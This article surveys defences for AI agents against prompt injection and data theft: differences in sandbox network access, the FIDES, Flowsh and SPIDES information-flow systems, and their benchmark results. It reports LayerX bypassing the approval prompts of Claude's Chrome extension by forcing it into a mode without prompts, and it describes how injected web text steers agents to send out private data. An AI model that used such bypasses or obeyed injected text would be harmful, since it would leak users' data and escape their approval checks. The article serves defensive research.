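Coding agents need third-party packages. Stanley describes ChatGPT struggling because it couldn't get a trivial package in its sandbox. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., November 2026), a study of agents' shell commands, allowed access to package sites even in its "Strict" sandbox.

This difference from browsers is smaller than it looks, because many websites depend on other companies' scripts. Packages are easier to handle in one way, because a company can copy them in advance and then close the connection, whereas an advertisement usually has to come from the advertising company's server while the page is open.

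Browsers also have shared standards and decades of old pages that they must not break, while agent runtimes have neither. Because no existing work relied on Codex having network access, OpenAI could launch it with the network closed. But this freedom may not last long, since some users soon came to depend on Codex's internet setting.

The lack of standards for agent sandboxes is a handicap. A website can send the same CSP to every major browser, but a project's developers have to learn a different set of controls for Codex, Copilot and Cursor. Users can't rely on the word "sandbox", because network access varies so much between the products that use it.

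### The architectural objection

*Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article from May 2026, argues that permissions are the wrong remedy for browser agents because "the underlying conflict is architectural". Browser security isolates websites from one another, but a browser agent is useful because it works across them. The article's main evidence is Claude's Chrome extension. Anthropic added prompts for sensitive actions on May 6, and the security company LayerX got around them within three hours by forcing the extension into a mode without prompts.

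That bypass shows that one set of prompts failed, but a limit outside the extension's control might have worked. The objection is stronger for tasks that need two sites, because a list that permits both cannot control what passes between them.

Information-flow control is a reply to this objection. It makes data carry labels, as SOPGuard does with origins, and checks them before an action takes effect. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label:

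- **Integrity** records whether data is trusted or untrusted. A mixture of the two is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** records who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The software around the model assumes that everything the model has read may have influenced what it writes, so the model does not have to keep its sources apart. As a result, a single untrusted page makes all later output untrusted. To limit this effect, the researchers' system, FIDES, can hide text behind a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the hidden text.

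FIDES stopped every prompt injection in a standard set of tests. Even with its policy checks turned off, its extra machinery lowered performance by 6.3% compared with a simple agent. Placeholders also do not suit tasks where the agent must know the content they replace, such as completing today's items on a to-do list.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

Kim and colleagues applied the method to the shell, where it is hard to predict what a command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a private design document with papers on the web. Their system, Flowsh, would handle the task as follows:

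1. The agent begins with the user's request, which is trusted. It downloads a paper, and Flowsh stores an "untrusted" label with the file.
2. The agent runs a command that reads the paper and the design document. Flowsh records every file the command opens and combines their labels. The result is untrusted, and only the user may read it.
3. If the command then tries to contact an outside server, a proxy refuses, even if the server is a package site. The agent can ask the user to approve another attempt.
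4. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh applies them if the labels permit, or asks the user about all of them together.

A fixed allowlist must permit the package site for the whole task or not at all, even though requests to it become much riskier after the second step.

The researchers tested GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a public set of 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times. They compared Flowsh with an open sandbox and with an allowlist based on Claude Code's defaults. One setting had an ideal approver who refused only actions that an attack had influenced, and the other had no approver.

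| Tasks | Sandbox | Completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Open | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Office | Allowlist | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% |
| Office | Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Open | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Allowlist | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

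With the ideal approver, Flowsh's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the open sandbox's on office tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. With no approvals, the gaps grew to 35.3 and 16.1 points.

Flowsh then blocked all 40 attacks that reached the agent, even though the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading hostile text. The open sandbox blocked none. The allowlist, a much simpler defence, stopped 36 of 39 and let the agent complete more tasks than Flowsh did. But the attacks that stole data sent it to the attacker's own server, so they did not test whether an attacker could collect it through a storage service on the allowlist.

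Without approvals, Flowsh completed only six of the 27 office-task runs that combined untrusted text with private data, but all 24 of the others. The Terminal-Bench result may therefore overstate how well Flowsh would perform in ordinary company work, because the researchers labelled the benchmark's files as public. A company would label its own code private, and Flowsh would then block many more connections after the agent had read a stranger's bug report.

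No real approver is ideal, but Flowsh prompts far less often. In 39 of 45 attack runs with the approver, Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself, so the user would not already have clicked through harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues had not yet tested whether real users make better decisions with the information Flowsh provides.

Flowsh also made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer on average. It ends background programs when a command finishes, which caused 21 of its failures on Terminal-Bench. Its labels are also imprecise, because it counts a file as read if a command merely opens it and gives everything from GitHub the same label.

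### Labels inside a web page

One label per website is too coarse for browser agents. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient, because an agent can copy a private message into a public comment on the same site. They also argue that it is unnecessary, because many useful tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops in a note, have to move data between sites.

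Their system, SPIDES, relies on the operators of trusted sites to label parts of each page. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, customers' reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as private. SPIDES hides untrusted and private text behind placeholders. If the agent asks to see the text, SPIDES reveals it but then further limits what the agent can do without approval.

The researchers tested five models on 28 linked websites that they had built and labelled themselves. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded against it. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, for which Wang and colleagues had reported no violations on their own benchmark. In the new test, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model, and they included attacks within one site, which SOPGuard was not designed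 to stop. SPIDES also prompted for approval more often, 1.84 times per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for people with disabilities, and expect most operators to manage the work. The history of CSP gives less reason for optimism, since hardly any of the sites Roth and colleagues studied adopted nonces. A coding agent needs less cooperation from outsiders, because a company can label its own files as private and treat every outside server as untrusted until someone has a reason to change the label.
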